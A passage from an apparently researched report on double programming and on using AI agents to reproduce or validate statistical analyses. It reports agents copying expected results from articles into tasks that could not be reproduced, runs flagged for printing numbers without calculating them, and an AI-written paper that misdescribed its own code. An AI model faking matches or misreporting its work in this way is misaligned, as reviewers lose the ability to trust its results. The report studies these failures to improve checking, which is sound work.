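When the two programs give different results, somebody has to find out why and decide which to correct, a process called reconciliation. The quickest way to finish it is for the validating programmer to change the second program until it gives the first program's answer. The final comparison then shows a perfect match but no longer tests whether the results are correct. A sound procedure requires a reason for every change beyond the fact that the two results differed.

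### From two files to a list of differences

Both programmers first freeze their work. Each saves their program, its output and its log, notes which version of the data they used, and puts any later change in a new version. Without the frozen copies, nobody can tell afterwards which program was wrong.

The next step is to match the records by a key, such as patient number and visit. In SAS, the standard tool for this is PROC COMPARE. SAS's *Comparisons Using PROC COMPARE* explains that the procedure pairs rows by an identifying variable if the user names one, and otherwise by position. If the production file lacks patient 3, matching by position compares its patient 4 with patient 3 in the other file, and every later row is also off by one. The R package diffdf is similar and also matches by position by default. Gower and Martin (2025), in *Introduction to diffdf*, warn that the package can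 flag every row when two datasets differ only in sort order.

Before comparing values, the programmers need to know whether both files contain the same patients and variables, and whether each variable has the same type. PROC COMPARE checks this first, then compares values only where the files match, so its closing message can mislead. *Speeding Up Your Validation Process* (Cheng, 2026) compares a file of four rows and three variables with one of six rows and four variables. One stores sex as text and the other as a number. PROC COMPARE still prints, correctly for the values it compared, "No unequal values were found. All values compared are exactly equal."

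A numeric return code is more reliable. SAS's *COMPARE Procedure* lists 16 kinds of difference, each with its own number, and the code is the sum of the numbers that apply. In Cheng's example, the extra rows add 128, the extra variable adds 2,048 and the conflicting types add 8,192, for a total of 10,368. Zero means the tool found no differences. Any other code below 64 means only descriptive details such as labels or formats differ. Cheng would accept those differences for a table but perhaps not for an analysis dataset. The comparison leaves out a table's titles, footnotes and column headings, so somebody has to read those.

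### How close is close enough?

PROC COMPARE requires numbers to be exactly equal unless the user sets a tolerance. Since two correct programs can differ in the last digits, most comparisons of calculated results need one. An absolute tolerance limits the difference between the two numbers, x and y. A relative tolerance limits the difference in proportion to their size:

relative difference = |x − y| / ((|x| + |y|)/2 + δ)

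Here δ is an optional small constant. Either kind of tolerance can hide a real difference or flag a meaningless one.

An absolute tolerance hides differences between small numbers. Gower and Martin show that with a tolerance of 0.001, diffdf reports no issues when comparing 0.0000011 with 0.00000011, although one is ten times the other. With the same tolerance, p-values of 0.0495 and 0.0504 would also count as equal, even though only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

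A relative tolerance hides differences between large numbers. According to SAS's *The COMPARE Procedure*, a programmer who sets a tolerance in PROC COMPARE without choosing a method gets a relative one, and the default value is 0.00001. SAS stores a date and time as the number of seconds since the start of 1960, now about 2.1 billion, and 0.00001 of that is nearly six hours. If one program puts a patient's first dose at 9 a.m. and the other at 2 p.m., the comparison counts the times as equal, even though those five hours could decide which blood pressure reading is the baseline.

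False alarms arise in the opposite places, near zero with a relative tolerance and among large numbers with an absolute one. If one program calculates an average change of exactly zero and the other gets 0.00000000000000006 because of rounding, the relative difference is 2, the largest possible for two numbers that don't have opposite signs. Setting δ above zero prevents this. The default tolerance in diffdf is about 0.000000015, and Gower-Page and Martin (2025) explain in the package's manual, *Dataframe Difference Tool*, that it is absolute unless the user sets a scale. Near one billion, neighboring numbers that a computer can ordinarily store are about 0.0000001 apart, so the package flags even the smallest possible rounding difference.

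Other PROC COMPARE settings can also hide differences. One option treats a missing value as equal to any value, so a blank would match −12. By default, the printed report also stops at 50 differences per variable and 500 in total, so a programmer who fixes every listed difference may not have seen them all.

The team should choose a tolerance for each variable before the first comparison, based on how large a difference must be to matter. Loosening a tolerance afterwards to get rid of a mismatch is another way of editing until the numbers match.

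### Five causes of a discrepancy

Once the list of discrepancies is complete, the team looks for the cause of each one. The examples below of an ambiguous rule and a software default are adapted from *Comparing JMP and SAS® for Validating Clinical Trials* (Schlotzhauer, 2010), but the headache numbers are invented.

| Cause | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Production error | The production program drops patients who have no laboratory results, although the specification includes everyone who received the drug | Correct the production program |
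| Validation error | The validating program subtracts in the wrong order and reports a change of 12 instead of −12 | Correct the validating program |
| Ambiguous specification | A patient was examined but never treated. One program carries the early reading forward to week 12, and the other leaves week 12 blank | Ask the specification's author, and write the answer into the specification |
| Software default | Of 100 patients, 12 report headaches and four did not answer. One package divides by 100 and gets 12%; the other divides by 96 and gets 12.5% | Find the intended denominator in the analysis plan and set it explicitly in both programs |
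| Changed data | The clinic corrects a reading from 138 to 136 after one program has run but before the other | Run both programs on the same version of the data |

A discrepancy can have more than one cause, and both programs may need correcting. One cause can also produce hundreds of discrepancies, so the number of mismatched rows is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. After making corrections, the team repeats the whole comparison, because a correction can introduce a new error or expose one that the old error had been cancelling out.

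AI systems can suggest why two programs disagree, but their suggestions need checking, because noticing a difference is easier than deciding which program departed from the instructions. Kohler and colleagues used an AI system to trace the differences between published results and their agents' reimplementations. When people audited a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 reported differences in the code were meaningful, but confirmed only 33 of 49 statements about where a difference came from. They were unsure about ten of the other 16.

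### Why the production result is not evidence

Suppose the production program gives a change of −8 for the patient in the blood pressure trial, and the validating program gives −12. The validating programmer guesses that the production program used the first-day reading of 146 as the baseline, tries it, and gets −8. The programmer now knows how the production program reached its number, but not whether 146 was the right baseline.

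If the programmer keeps the change, the next comparison will find no differences. The team then has two programs with the same mistake and a record that the result passed. This is worse than if both programs had contained the mistake from the start, because the check had found it and the programmer removed the evidence.

The team should check the specification first. If it doesn't settle the disagreement, its author should decide which reading is correct, preferably without knowing which reading produced which number. The team can't treat the production result as evidence of its own correctness, because that result is what they are testing. They shouldn't assume the validating result is correct either, since an error in it may have caused the discrepancy.

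Experimenting to find a cause is still useful. The programmer in the example can now ask the author specifically whether the baseline should include a reading from the day of the first dose. But the programmer should change the official validating program only after the author has answered.

Sometimes both calculations are legitimate, but only one follows the trial's analysis plan. Schlotzhauer gives the example of software that prints two sets of confidence intervals for patients' average age in each treatment group, one using a standard deviation pooled across the groups and the other using each group's own.

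A preference for a particular result can also influence these decisions. Schlotzhauer recommends settling as many of them as possible while the team is using a dummy randomisation, which assigns each patient to a made-up treatment group. The programmers can then test their code and agree on how to handle missing values without knowing which choice would make the drug look better.

### Protecting the second answer

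The most important safeguard is a blind first submission: the validating programmer hands in a finished result before seeing any production output. Many companies would have to change their routine to do this, because Finnemeyer and Phares describe a habit of checking along the way.

The team should also keep a log of the discrepancies found in that first comparison. Each entry should record both original values, the cause, the person who settled it, the evidence they used and the program that changed. Many tracking systems would lose this information. Cheng's sample code, for example, adds the outcome of each comparison to a shared file and then deletes all but the latest one for each table, so a table that failed six times looks the same as one that passed at once. Keeping the old results would preserve the history of outcomes, but somebody would still have to record the causes.

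A log of this kind would supply the error counts that the industry lacks. Suppose 40 tables all eventually pass, and the log records nine first-pass discrepancies: four production errors, three validation errors and two caused by unclear rules. From the log, but not from the final list of passes, a manager can see that the second program caught four production errors and that two rules need rewriting before the next trial.

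If the programmers can't agree, an adjudicator can choose between their interpretations, preferably without knowing which one is the production programmer's. Alternatively, a third programmer could write the analysis again without seeing either version. The third version is most useful for showing where the interpretations diverge, since a two-to-one majority doesn't prove that the majority is right.

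The team can also keep withholding the production values after the first comparison. Two settings in PROC COMPARE, used together, list which variables differ for each record without printing their values. The validating programmer then learns that the two programs differ on the change for patient 17, but not that the production program got −8. For a yes/no variable, though, knowing that the answers differ reveals the other answer. And a programmer who can run the comparison freely can keep trying alternatives until the record disappears from the list. Somebody else should therefore run it, and the programmer should give a reason for each revision.

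The team could also hold back part of the data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that search through many forecasting methods. The agent searches on one part of the data, and the researcher judges its final choice on the rest. The paper calls this "a practical guardrail" and not a full cure. In double programming, the team could reconcile the results for half of the patients and then compare the other half. This would expose a programmer who had patched individual records to make them match, but not one who had copied a rule, because a program that wrongly uses 146-type readings for the first half of the patients will also use them for the second.

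### AI systems that can see the answer

The same risk applies to AI agents, which can try far more alternatives than a person would. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent can see the expected results. They gave Claude Code and Codex the data and original code for 54 articles and set 221 tasks. Ten of the tasks lacked something essential, so the correct response was that the result could not be reproduced.

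Without the articles, both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks in each of three runs. With the articles, Claude Code recognised them in only 19 of 30 attempts and Codex in 27. In the other cases, the agents tended to take the expected number from the article. Their accuracy over all 221 tasks still rose slightly, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have thought that access to the articles helped.

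The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex's score on the impossible tasks fell to 18 out of 30. Claude Code's was 21, about the same as with the article alone, so seeing the published results seems to have caused the errors even without the instruction to match them. Ten tasks are a small sample, and the models date from early 2026, but these are serious errors for a checker to make.

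Removing the results may not be enough if an agent can still identify the study. On another set of social-science tasks, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors' names. Without that information, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

### A program that revises until it matches

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deliberately compares its work with the published results. The system receives an article, the data and a codebook that explains the variables. A language model, GPT-5.2, describes the target table and writes a guide to constructing each variable. The model then writes a program, which the system runs.

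Next, the model compares the output with the published table and scores their alignment from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the model writes a report on the differences, in which it labels the published numbers "true" and suggests corrections. For the next attempt, it receives the best program so far, the most recent program and the reports on both. The system stops when the score reaches 95 or after 100 attempts.

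Kubota and colleagues tested the system on a 1996 sociology article by Bryson about the kinds of music Americans dislike, based on a national survey from 1993. They ran it separately for each of the article's three tables and its one figure, at a total cost of about $55.

| Target | Attempts | Best score | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 100 | 74 | 18th |
| Table 2 | 100 | 63 | 78th |
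| Table 3 | 100 | 85 | 58th |
| Figure 1 | 24 | 95 | 24th |

Only the figure reached the threshold. The first table relates the number of musical styles people dislike to their education, income and other characteristics. On the third attempt, the program treated ethnicity as missing for 93% of respondents, which left 37 people in one of the models instead of 756. The best attempt included all 756 people. Its coefficient for education was −0.260, compared with the published −0.246, but its coefficient for being Hispanic had the wrong sign.

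The loop is good at finding choices that the article doesn't explain. Bryson's article does not say how it identified Hispanic respondents, so the system had to work out a definition. In the third table, the system matched the number of people who gave each rating but divided those who gave none differently. For jazz, the article has 38 people who didn't know the music and 15 who did not answer, while the program had 48 and 5. Both pairs add up to 53, so the uncertainty is about how to sort the same 53 people, which an author could clear up in one sentence.

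The loop is weak confirmation of the published results. Two of the researchers also reproduced the article by hand, which took about 45 hours, but they did not recover its central finding that racism predicts a dislike of music associated with minorities. The system's coefficient was 0.132, very close to the published 0.130. Kubota and colleagues consider this a success for the system, but it had produced 92 working versions of that table and kept the one most like the original. The average score was 23.6. The human team worried that unclear definitions invite "force-fitting" to match the numbers.

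Trying different combinations of undocumented choices can reproduce a published number by luck. If an article leaves ten yes-or-no choices undocumented, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of the analysis. Suppose the target is a single number printed to two decimals, and each version is equally likely to give any of 100 values. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one matches by luck is over 99.9%. For a match on three unrelated numbers, the chance is only about 0.1%. Numbers in a real table are usually related, which makes a lucky match more likely, but matching a large table exactly is still good evidence that the search has found what the authors did.

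A match with the published numbers is not evidence that those numbers are right. Kubota and colleagues mention a well-known economics paper on public debt whose main result depended partly on a spreadsheet error. A system that scores programs by their similarity to the published table would give a correct program a low score and reward one that reproduced the error. Kubota and colleagues sensibly suggest that people investigate when a difference persists after many attempts. However, as the system gets better at searching, it will match wrong numbers more often, and fewer differences will remain to prompt an investigation.

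Researchers can keep the independent check separate from the search for explanations by doing the check first. The system writes its program without access to the published results, and the researchers freeze and score that attempt. They can then reveal the results and let the system search for the choices that explain any differences. The researchers ask the article's authors about each change it finds, and they keep the first score on record regardless of how later attempts turn out.

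## What have people found by redoing AI-run analyses themselves?

In the few published cases, people who redid an AI-run analysis mostly got main results close to the AI system's. They also found errors that were not evident from its report, usually in how it had selected or prepared the data. Few people redo these analyses because doing the work by hand can take weeks, even if the AI system needed only hours. More often, people read the system's code or judge whether its report makes sense, and these checks catch different errors.

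### A study of voting by mail

In 2020 the political scientist Andy Hall and three colleagues published a study of what happens when a county mails a ballot to every registered voter. They compared counties in California, Utah and Washington that had adopted this policy at different times. Turnout rose by about two percentage points, and the Democrats' share of the vote hardly changed.

In January 2026 Hall had Claude Code repeat the study and extend it to the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. The work took less than an hour. Hall told Matt Grossmann in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (2026) that Claude had also written the instructions, and that he had mostly just said "continue" at the end of each stage.

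Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then did the extension by hand. Straus and Hall (2026) compare the two versions in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* Straus loosely followed the instructions given to Claude Code, but he collected the new data himself and wrote his own R code.

Both versions reproduced the published estimates exactly on the original data. This was the easiest part because both started from the finished dataset that the original researchers had shared, so neither tested how the researchers had built it.

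Collecting the new data was harder. Straus found no table of when each California county adopted the policy, so he pieced the dates together from a state website and the counties' own plans. Claude Code had the same date for 29 of 30 counties. For the elections both had collected, their figures for vote share and turnout correlated above 0.999. But Claude Code left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, although its instructions called for them. Straus ended up with 2,609 observations of vote share and Claude Code with 2,376.

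| Estimated effect of the policy | Original study, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, to 2024 | Straus, with treatment redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share (main model) | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Turnout (simplest model) | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

An estimate of 0.003 means 0.3 percentage points. Its standard error is also 0.003, so the gap between 0.003 and 0.004 is trivial. The missing races mattered little because every county in Utah and Washington already had the policy throughout the new period. The turnout estimates differ more, perhaps because Claude Code departed from the original definition and counted only votes for president. In a model that gives each county its own linear trend, the turnout estimates were 0.020 and 0.015.

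### One unclear web page and one new law

Claude Code got one county wrong, recording Imperial County as having the policy in 2024 when the county did not vote to adopt it until July 2025. Straus had made the same mistake at first because the state's website was confusing, and corrected it only after he read a press release about the vote. If he had not read it, the two versions would have agreed on all 30 counties and both would have been wrong about Imperial. Using a person instead of a second AI system to redo the analysis does not prevent matching errors if the person and the first AI system rely on the same unclear page, so one of them has to check another source.

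Rebuilding the data also raised a question about what counted as treatment. The original study counted a California county as treated once it adopted the Voter's Choice Act, and Claude Code kept this definition. But in 2020 the state guaranteed every voter a mail ballot, and it later made this permanent. If the treatment is receiving a ballot by mail, every California county was treated from 2020 onwards. Under that definition, Straus's main estimate rises from 0.004 to 0.009, and the new elections add almost no information because no untreated counties remain for comparison.

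Comparing 0.003 with 0.004 would not have raised this question, because both estimates use the old definition. Claude Code did not mention the new law, and Hall thinks most research assistants wouldn't have either.

Claude Code did worse on analyses that went beyond the original study. It skipped a question in its instructions about whether the effects had changed after 2018. Straus found that in the main model the effect on the Democratic vote share was 0.019 lower after 2018 than before. For another analysis, Claude Code wrote in its paper that it used only California counties that eventually adopted the act, but its code explicitly includes counties that never did. Straus found this contradiction by reading the code, but still could not work out exactly what Claude Code had done in the analysis.

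This is one audit of one paper, and Hall describes the task as close to a best case because the method already existed and the government publishes the data in good order. Straus was not blind to Claude Code's paper, which was already public, so he could have looked harder for mistakes where his numbers differed from Claude Code's than where they matched. Hall also had a stake in the outcome because he was an author of the original study and ran Claude Code, although Straus carried out the audit independently of him.

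### The same mistake in run after run

A single run cannot show whether an AI system would repeat a mistake. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis*, tested this with data on 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One of the researchers had led an earlier study of these eyes and published its data and R program. They used that program as the reference.

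The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes: Chat, which only converses; Code, which runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom. In the first of three tasks, the agent only proposed research questions. In the second, it received the outcomes to study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the third, it received a finished plan. The researchers ran each combination of mode and task three times, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen of them included an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

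One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a chart. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs and one of the three Cowork runs included only 5,794. The researchers traced the 184 missing eyes to a strict inequality, such as testing for "more than" instead of "at least". Comparing any two of the Chat and Code runs would not have revealed the error, because they all included the same wrong group of patients.

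Comparing the main result with the reference would not have exposed the error either; someone had to compare the number of eyes. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the 184 eyes.

With a finished plan, seven of the eight completed runs got the patient group right, but a different error appeared. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the Cox regression, and the reason for it. Every run that followed the plan in cutting each eye's follow-up into intervals included the injections anyway. The reference hazard ratio for an eye's initial vision was 1.434. Four of the eight runs came close to it, and the other four gave between 1.22 and 1.26. Three of those four, one from each mode, round to 1.26, so any two of them could have seemed to confirm each other in a table with two decimals, even though one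 also had the wrong number of eyes.

Some discrepancies were harmless. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter on the chart, while the reference reported 1.434 per five letters. These results agree, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44.

A good plan also didn't guarantee a good program. The agent's most detailed plan excluded the injections, but the program that followed included them, while the vaguest plan led to a program with the right patients. In one of the worst runs, the agent cut the follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. It then reported that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical, and wrote a confident explanation for it.

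The experts compared each run's numbers with the reference and read the code only when a run deviated, rather than writing new programs for this study. They may therefore have missed errors that left the numbers unchanged. The reference itself ignored that two eyes can belong to the same patient, and several variables violated an assumption of the Cox model. The agent's programs repeated both faults, so comparing them with the reference could not reveal either. The researchers found these faults by running separate diagnostic tests.

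Wu and colleagues used one model, one pre-cleaned dataset, and only three runs per combination, so the exact error rates mean little. The recurrence of errors is more informative, because it suggests that rerunning the same agent is a poor way to find its mistakes.

### Differences that begin in data preparation

Repeated runs can also disagree, and it helps to know at which step they diverge. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to analyse 3,718 government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and gave the instructions either all at once or one step at a time. They ran each of the 48 combinations ten times, which gave them 480 attempts to compare with a human analyst's work.

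The task had five steps:

1. Combine 12 yearly files.
2. Mark each appointment that repeats an earlier one, with the same person, position and organisation.
3. Calculate each organisation's reappointment rate for each year.
4. Run a regression of that rate on the number of appointments.
5. Draw a chart.

The models matched the human analyst least often at steps 2 and 3. They matched more often on the regression and the chart, though the chart counted as a match whenever the program produced an image file.

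The instructions for steps 2 and 3 seemed complete but left choices open. If a person appears twice in the same year, the program's sort order can determine which record counts as the first appointment. About 1.5% of the records do not name an organisation, and a program can drop them or treat the blank as a separate organisation. These choices change the data used in the regression.

The estimated slopes formed clusters, some positive and some negative. Most, like the human analyst's, were too close to zero to be statistically significant, but a few attempts could have led to the opposite conclusion. A reviewer who compared only the conclusions would have missed most of the differences. This supports the clinical-trial practice of comparing intermediate datasets as well as final tables.

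Setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee the same result every time. When the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always lower, so the results of two AI-written programs might be closer to each other than to a person's.

Cui and Alexander do not assume that the human analyst was right, and they stress that a different result is not necessarily wrong. They also did not let the models run their code and correct it. Google's Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it received all the instructions together, but none when it received them in steps. Those attempts failed because its second program always looked for a file in the wrong place. An agent that could see the error message would probably have fixed that, but it would have seen no such message about the sorting or the blank organisations.

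### Recomputing an AI scientist's findings

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours searching a dataset for discoveries and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code per run. Rewriting that much code by hand is hardly practical, so Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked experts to test 102 individual statements from three of the system's reports.

The experts checked statements based on data analysis by writing their own analyses, using the dataset and the report but not the code. They confirmed 85.5% of these statements (47 of 55, working back from the published percentages). In one of the failures, Kosmos had reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in mouse brains. The expert found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, which nobody could have learned from the report, and thought Kosmos had mixed up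 some mice's values.

This was reimplementation, but looser than double programming. The experts knew the claimed result before they started, and they could accept a statement when their analysis supported its central idea, even if the numbers differed. The developers also organised the test and chose the reports.

For statements that interpreted the results, the experts had instructions to judge only whether the conclusion was reasonable, without analysing any data. They accepted 57.9% of these statements. The reported overall accuracy of 79.4% combines these judgements with the recomputed results and with statements that the experts checked against the scientific literature. The relevant figure for the accuracy of the system's calculations is 85.5%.

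In another comparison in the paper, Kosmos analysed measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Scientists had already analysed the same data but had not published their results, and Kosmos did not have those results. Its estimates for the 15 substances that changed most were almost identical to the scientists', and it reached the same main conclusion, but only nine of its top 15 substances matched theirs. Small differences in the estimates or the selection rules can evidently change a ranked list substantially.

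In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who are outside the company, reconstructed three Kosmos analyses about radiation and checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well as the ones Kosmos picked.

Kosmos had proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells respond to it. In the reconstruction, the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. The data covered only four cell lines, too few to give the claim much support, because even a perfect ranking in one direction or the other would occur by chance one time in 12.

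Another proposal named two genes in breast cancer cells. One of them, CDO1, correlated at 0.70 with the response it was supposed to predict, which only 0.4% of random genes equalled. The other did no better than chance. The third proposal was a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer would return. It ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores, but the size of its effect was ordinary. Nusrat and Nusrat count one finding as supported, one as uncertain and one as false, leaving out the failed breast cancer gene.

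A second programmer could have reproduced the correlation of −0.40 to the last digit without learning that random genes do as well.

### Reading and judging instead of redoing

The time required is the obvious reason most people do not redo AI-run analyses. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), expert reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 37 working days to reproduce an AI system's research by hand. They reviewed the work of several systems without reproducing it and still found serious errors. One system had run 159 statistical tests without adjusting for the number of tests. About eight would look significant by chance even if there were no real effects. Another had filled in missing values before separating the training data from the test data, which lets information leak from one to the other.

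An expert can recognise mistakes like these from a good description of the method, but only if the program does what the description says. Human experts passed most of the analyses in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They judged whether each method was sound from the research question, a description of the data and a structured summary of the method, so an analysis with a sensible summary and a faulty program could have passed.

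Reading the code can reveal such a fault even when comparing the results does not. In four of the eye-disease runs, the agent included the forbidden injection count and still got nearly the right hazard ratio. Comparing the results would have missed the extra variable, which a check of the regression formula against the plan would have revealed. Wu and colleagues recommend that experts check the formula and the rules for selecting patients before they accept any result, though they warn that these checks take up much of the time the agent saves.

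When an analysis consists of many small, similar tasks, people can redo a sample of them. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps a meta-analysis up to date by extracting results from new papers. Its developers extracted results themselves and compared them with the system's field by field, including for a sample of 30 papers after they had finished building it. They call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Their caution is justified, because even if the system made no errors on a random sample of 30 papers, it could still be making errors in roughly a tenth of the papers it reads.

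## Can an AI system reimplement an analysis that someone else wrote?

The best AI agents can rebuild most results in a published social-science paper closely enough to support the same conclusion, given only the data and a description of the methods. They get exactly the same numbers much less often, so an AI validating programmer would raise many false alarms. It is harder to tell how many real errors it would catch, because most tests use published results that somebody had already reproduced.

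### Rewriting 48 papers from their methods

Kohler and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind. Their system hides the original code and results from the agent that writes the second program. They applied it to 48 papers from economics and political science journals, with 222 tables containing about 14,000 numbers. The original code averaged 5,600 lines per paper.

First, a language model reads the whole paper and writes out the methods, including which observations to drop, how to construct each variable and which regression produced each column of each table. It is told to leave out results and conclusions, and its output is checked for stray numerals. Another model copies the published tables and makes a blank version that keeps only the row and column labels. A model also selects the least processed version of the data files available, so that the comparison can cover data preparation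 too.

The agent receives the methods, the blank tables and the data in a separate folder, and writes one Python program per table to fill in the blanks. Most of the original code was in Stata or R, and none of the papers used mainly Python, so the agents were also working in a different language from the original analyses. Because the paper and its code remained on the same machine, outside the folder, Kohler and colleagues searched the agents' activity logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and repeated any run in which they found a leak. They also looked for programs that printed numbers without calculating them. An AI reviewer flagged this as at least a possibility in 42 of 335 runs, but those runs scored lower on average than the others.

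An ordinary program then compares the new tables with the published ones, cell by cell. A language model would be a poor choice for this step. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested an ordinary checking program and two AI judges on the same evidence, which contained 553 planted faults. The program found all of them, and the judges found 62% and 58%.

In the last step, another agent receives the original code and tries to explain the differences. Nobody revises the second program after that. In Kubota and colleagues' matching loop, however, the model sees the published table while it is writing the program.

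### Same sign, different number

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run programs. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the regression coefficients the agents produced had the same sign as the published ones. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%, so the lower figure is not impressive. GPT-5.4 had both the best and the worst result, in different scaffolds, so the model alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will do as a validating programmer.

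Over 80% of the best combination's coefficients also differed from the originals by no more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A standard error measures a coefficient's statistical uncertainty, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent recovered the finding, but far too lenient for checking a program. In the study of voting by mail, redefining the treatment moved the main estimate from 0.004 to 0.009. With a standard error of 0.003, those two results would count as agreeing.

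Double programming normally requires the numbers to match to the last printed digit. The strongest agents matched a little over 40% of the coefficients they produced this closely, so an exact comparison would have flagged up to 60%. Only about a quarter of the best agent's tables earned the top grade, which required numbers within roughly 2% of the published ones on average. Some of the largest differences were trivial, since an agent might report an amount in cents where the paper used dollars.

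These percentages leave out cells that the agent failed to fill in. The best combination produced a usable number for 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to reproduce. If the missing ones are counted as failures, its sign agreement falls from 91% to about 78%, and the share within 1.96 standard errors falls from just over 80% to about 70%. A missing number is less dangerous than a wrong one because people can see that the check did not happen, but someone still has to do it another way.

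The agents' results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues had two of the combinations reproduce 20 of the papers three times each. Between two runs, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases. A discrepancy between a production program and a single run of an AI agent is therefore weak evidence of an error. It would make sense to run the agent several times and start by investigating the discrepancies that appear every time. Agreement between the runs would not show that the agent was right, as the eye-disease study found.

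Kohler and colleagues found no significant difference in grades between five papers published before the models' training data ended and five published afterwards. This suggests that the models were not relying on results they remembered from training, though the sample is small. Remembering the results would also have been of limited use, because the agents had to write working programs.

### What papers leave out

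Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of the differences to the papers, which often omitted details of what the code did. Most of these omissions are small. One paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how well a model's variables predict an outcome, without saying which of several versions it had used. One agent used its software's default, while another rebuilt the version that the original Stata command calculates and came closer to the published figure. Another paper did not explain its survey codes, so one agent took A1 and A2 to mean support for the Democrats, when the correct codes were A4 and A5.

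Better agents worked from the same incomplete descriptions but had fewer differences of this kind, because they guessed the missing details correctly more often. Correct guesses help an agent match published results, but in a check they hide the gaps in the description. The team would learn about a gap only if the agent also had to list its assumptions.

It is uncertain how often the paper or the agent is at fault, since the human auditors could confirm only two-thirds of the causes they examined. Two auditors who judged the same 27 cases agreed on the cause in 13. The result also depends on which model classifies the causes. For one set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45%.

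A newer test with a stronger model suggests that the agent's own mistakes may now cause only a small share of failed reproductions. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce 20 papers based on a large American cancer registry. They divided the papers' findings into 2,190 claims, such as the average age at diagnosis for one type of cancer. The agent reproduced 77.4% of them. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. The rate for individual papers ranged from 53% to over 99%.

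| Reason the agent did not reproduce a claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data missing or revised since publication | 251 |
| Mistake by the agent | 48 |
| Description too vague | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
| Cause unknown | 26 |
| Probable mistake in extracting or grading the claim | 20 |

The registry had removed Detroit from its data in 2022, for example, so nobody could exactly rebuild some of the older groups of patients from the current files. A company checking its own analysis would have the right version of the data. Excluding the 251 claims affected by data problems, the agent failed to reproduce only about 9% of the claims. However, it had access to the full paper, including the results, so this was not an independent reimplementation.

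To call a reversed inequality in code a mistake, a reader needs a separate statement of what the program was meant to do. Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what the researchers did, and that the paper should explain why. That does not work as a standard for finding errors, because if the code defines the analysis, the code can't be wrong.

### False alarms and missed errors

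Kohler's study started with 109 papers examined by the Institute for Replication, which coordinates reproductions of social-science research. The researchers kept the 59 whose results the institute had reproduced perfectly, then dropped those without usable data or tables, which left 48. Selecting papers this way is sensible for measuring the agents' ability, because failures are less likely to come from faulty materials. But it also means the study mostly measures how often an AI validating programmer would raise a false alarm, not how many errors it would catch.

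A system that scores well at catching errors may not score well at agreeing with correct results, and vice versa. A program that printed random numbers would catch nearly every error, because it would disagree with nearly every result, right or wrong. A program that copied the production results would never raise a false alarm, but it would also never catch an error. An agent that reproduces published results well could be skilled, or it could be good at guessing what other researchers usually do, including their usual mistakes.

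The false alarm rate still matters because it determines how much work the check creates. Suppose that 5 of 100 production results are wrong and that the agent exposes all five. If it reproduces 80% of the correct results, the team has to investigate 24 discrepancies, 19 of which are false alarms. If it reproduces only 40% of the correct results, the team has to investigate 62 discrepancies, 57 of which are false alarms. After the first few dozen false alarms, the investigators may start to assume that every discrepancy is the agent's error.

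Some of the mismatches in Kohler's study may have come from errors in the original analyses. The institute verified the 48 papers by running the authors' code, which can miss coding errors, so a few of the papers probably contain them, as about a quarter of the studies in Brodeur's larger project did. When the agent followed the paper but the original code did something else, the mismatch counted against the agent. The system did label whether the paper had left something out or contradicted the code, and a contradiction could well be an error in the original analysis.

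### A randomised experiment with known errors

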